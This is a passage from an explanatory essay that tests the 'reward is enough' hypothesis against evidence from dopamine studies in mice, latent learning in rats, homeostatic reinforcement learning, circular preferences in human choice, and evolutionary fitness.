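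The two theories often predict the same responses, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests to separate them. In one, untrained mice got drops of sugar water at random moments, about every 12 seconds. The first drops were the least expected, so the prediction error should have been largest then and shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. In another test, mice learned that sugar followed a sound by 3 seconds, and the researchers then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted, but their dopamine response to the sound did not significantly change, although a later reward should be worth less. Very weak discounting of delayed rewards could explain the second result, but not the first.

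Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the view that dopamine signals prediction errors. Their mice learned that one odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. One group then began to get extra water without warning, while another got the same amount of extra water after a different odour. In both groups, half of all the water now followed odour A, so mice that looked back from the water to its cause should have responded to odour A in the same way. Instead, mice that got water without warning licked less after odour A and had a much smaller dopamine response to it. In the other group, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell much less.

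A prediction-error learner can behave like this if it also estimates the value of the time between odours. Unannounced water makes that time more valuable, so the arrival of odour A is less of an improvement. But the simplest version of the theory ignores waiting time and predicts no difference between the groups. Researchers therefore have some freedom to make the theory fit the results by choosing what the animal represents, much as people can make the reward hypothesis fit by choosing a reward afterwards. Qian and colleagues partly answer this worry by training neural networks on prediction errors and showing that the networks developed suitable representations without anyone designing them.

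Researchers still dispute whether animals learn from prediction errors or by working backwards from outcomes to cues. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. Ten pairings of a sound with sugar in an hour would teach a mouse about as much as twenty, whereas ordinary prediction-error models predict more learning from twenty. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) found that mice truly unlearned a link between a cue and an outcome only when the outcome came without the cue, which also favours learning backwards.

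This is a dispute about method, and Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis doesn't depend on how it turns out.

Other dopamine signals seem unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of tones. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when the mice moved to one side. This response shrank as the movement became a predictable reaction to the tones, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced them. The response did not depend on how much reward the mice got. When the researchers artificially triggered dopamine release there as the mice chose a side, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice.

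In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it started by choosing at random and then reinforced its random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors mastered it, and a learner with both did so faster. Consistent with this, switching off cells in the region in mice made no significant difference early in training, but it had a growing effect once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

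So animals seem to find the right action through reward, and repetition then makes it a habit. This contradicts the idea that reward drives every change in the brain, but it is compatible with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because a fast and reliable habit usually helps an animal get more of what it wanted.

### The rats that learned without food

A much older experiment challenges the role of reward in learning more directly. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day.

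The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while the others improved only a little. But on the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had eaten there from the start. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days when they found no food in it. Psychologists call this latent learning because it doesn't show until the animal has a use for it.

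A simple Q-learning agent would not have done this. If all its estimates started at zero and it got no reward for ten days, they would still be zero on the eleventh. An agent that also learned a model of the maze could have used the model as soon as it found food. Silver and colleagues allow for such models, and the rats' knowledge did eventually help them get food. The experiment therefore refutes the view that animals learn only what reward reinforces, but is consistent with the view that their abilities serve reward.

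Another possible reply is that the rats did have a reward. They may have found exploring rewarding, or liked being taken out of the maze at the end. Natural selection could have made exploration rewarding because knowing one's surroundings is often useful. Similarly, in the simulation with boxes, the best reward encouraged agents to open the boxes before they contained any food.

Some findings about dopamine seem to support the idea that novelty is rewarding, but they don't prove it. Schultz and colleagues noted that new stimuli activate dopamine neurons, usually for only a few presentations. Kutlu (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, let rats learn which neutral cues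 went together before any of the cues had been paired with a reward. Dopamine tracked the rats' errors in predicting those cues, and later their errors in predicting reward. So a burst of dopamine at a strange sound might mean only that the rat hadn't predicted the sound.

A reward for exploring, like the reward for understanding that Sutton suggested for lever-pressing animals, explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the learning it is supposed to explain. But a rat that finds new places rewarding should press a lever to get into one, give up a little food to do so, and lose interest once it knows the place well. Researchers could also carry rats through the maze in a basket, so that the rats made no choices for a reward to reinforce. If those rats learned the route equally well, their learning could be explained without a reward for exploring.

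### Deriving reward from the body

It would be easier to avoid inventing rewards if we could work them out from something measurable. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to do this in 2014, called homeostatic reinforcement learning. The body has ideal levels of sugar, water, temperature and so on. Its drive, $D$, is a single number that measures how far it is from all of them, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

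$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

In a simplified example with one need, suppose the ideal blood sugar is 10 units and the drive is the square of the distance from it. A meal that adds 3 units to a level of 4 reduces the drive from 36 to 9, so the reward is 27. The same meal at a level of 9 raises the drive from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3. This matches Schultz and colleagues' observation that the value of a reward depends on the animal's internal state.

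Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal can't change its present drive, $D_0$, so it can increase its return only by keeping its future drives low.

The theory explains some behaviour that looks odd at first. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, and rats that have learned to expect an injection of alcohol after a signal start to warm up when they notice the signal. Suppose the injection lowers a rat's temperature by 3 units. If the rat does nothing, its drive rises to 9. If it first warms up by 1 unit, its drive is 1 before the injection and 4 afterwards, a total of 5 if we ignore discounting over such a short time.

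Animals find food less rewarding when it goes straight into the stomach than when they can taste it, even if it meets the same need. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how well a food will meet a need. This also explains why rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

Researchers can use this theory to predict an animal's choices from its measured sugar and water levels, though they still have to find out how the animal weighs hunger against thirst. The theory is less helpful with curiosity and play, which have no obvious ideal level. It also implies that an animal whose needs are all met, like the pet squirrel with a full bowl, has nothing more to gain.

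### Preferences that go in circles

A single drive can combine many needs, but people's choices may not follow any single number. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested this with five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He displayed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart.

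He selected eight students who had shown signs of circular preferences in a first session, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Most of them tended to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the two were neighbours, since the chances of winning looked much the same. When they compared the first gamble with the last, they tended to choose the one with the better chance. Their preferences violated transitivity because they preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, yet preferred the last to the first.

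Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in 2011 that such data don't prove that anyone ever held circular preferences, because people change their minds from one occasion to the next. In the earlier example, three flats rank A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on distance from work. If a flat-hunter cares about only one of these each day, and about each equally often, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Her choices are circular on average, even though her preferences are never circular on any particular day.

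The probabilities of someone's choices can help distinguish changing preferences from circular ones. In any ranking of three flats, either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true. So if someone always has some ranking, even one that changes, the probabilities of these three preferences must add up to between 1 and 2. The flat-hunter's add up to exactly 2, so she passes. For someone who always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, they would add up to 3. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to earlier data and to a new experiment with gambles like Tversky's, and found that almost everyone's choices were consistent with changing but transitive preferences.

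This considerably weakens the evidence for circular preferences, especially since Tversky had picked people who were likely to show them. However, it doesn't show that people maximise one fixed reward. The flat-hunter has no fixed scores for the flats either. A single reward function can describe her only if her state includes what she cares about that day, and psychologists would need to measure that independently of which flat she chose.

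Circular preferences would count mainly against the reward hypothesis, since a person who has them still needs to estimate the chances and remember the prizes.

### Reward and reproductive success

Schaffner and colleagues call a way of seeing "fitness-maximizing" if it earns the most reward in their task. In evolutionary biology, however, fitness is success in leaving descendants, and an animal can get a great deal of reward without it. Schultz and colleagues describe experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, and often chose this over food and sex. Behavior can also serve fitness without bringing rewards such as satiety. Many female octopuses, for example, stop eating while they guard their eggs and die at about the time the eggs hatch.

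Silver and colleagues count reproductive success among a squirrel's possible rewards, but they also suggest that animals learn from a separate, intrinsic reward. Each claim is reasonable by itself, but someone who explains the rat's behavior by intrinsic reward and the octopus's by reproductive success can explain almost any animal's behavior, which makes the hypothesis unfalsifiable.

The two claims are also about different agents. An agent has to observe its reward, and a squirrel doesn't observe how many grandchildren it will have, so fitness could be a reward only for something like a whole population over many generations. Experiments on dopamine in individual mice provide no evidence about whether maximizing fitness at that scale produces intelligence.

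Squirrels probably evolved the ability to remember where they hid their nuts mainly because those with poor memories left fewer young. Hunger explains how a squirrel uses that memory in a particular winter. Biologists can test the evolutionary explanation by comparing species. In 1989 John Krebs and colleagues found that songbirds that store food have a larger hippocampus for their size than songbirds that don't. The hippocampus is a brain region important for spatial memory. Later comparisons gave mixed results. Even a clear result would show only that hiding food favours a good memory over many generations, not that a bird could acquire one by trial and error during its life.
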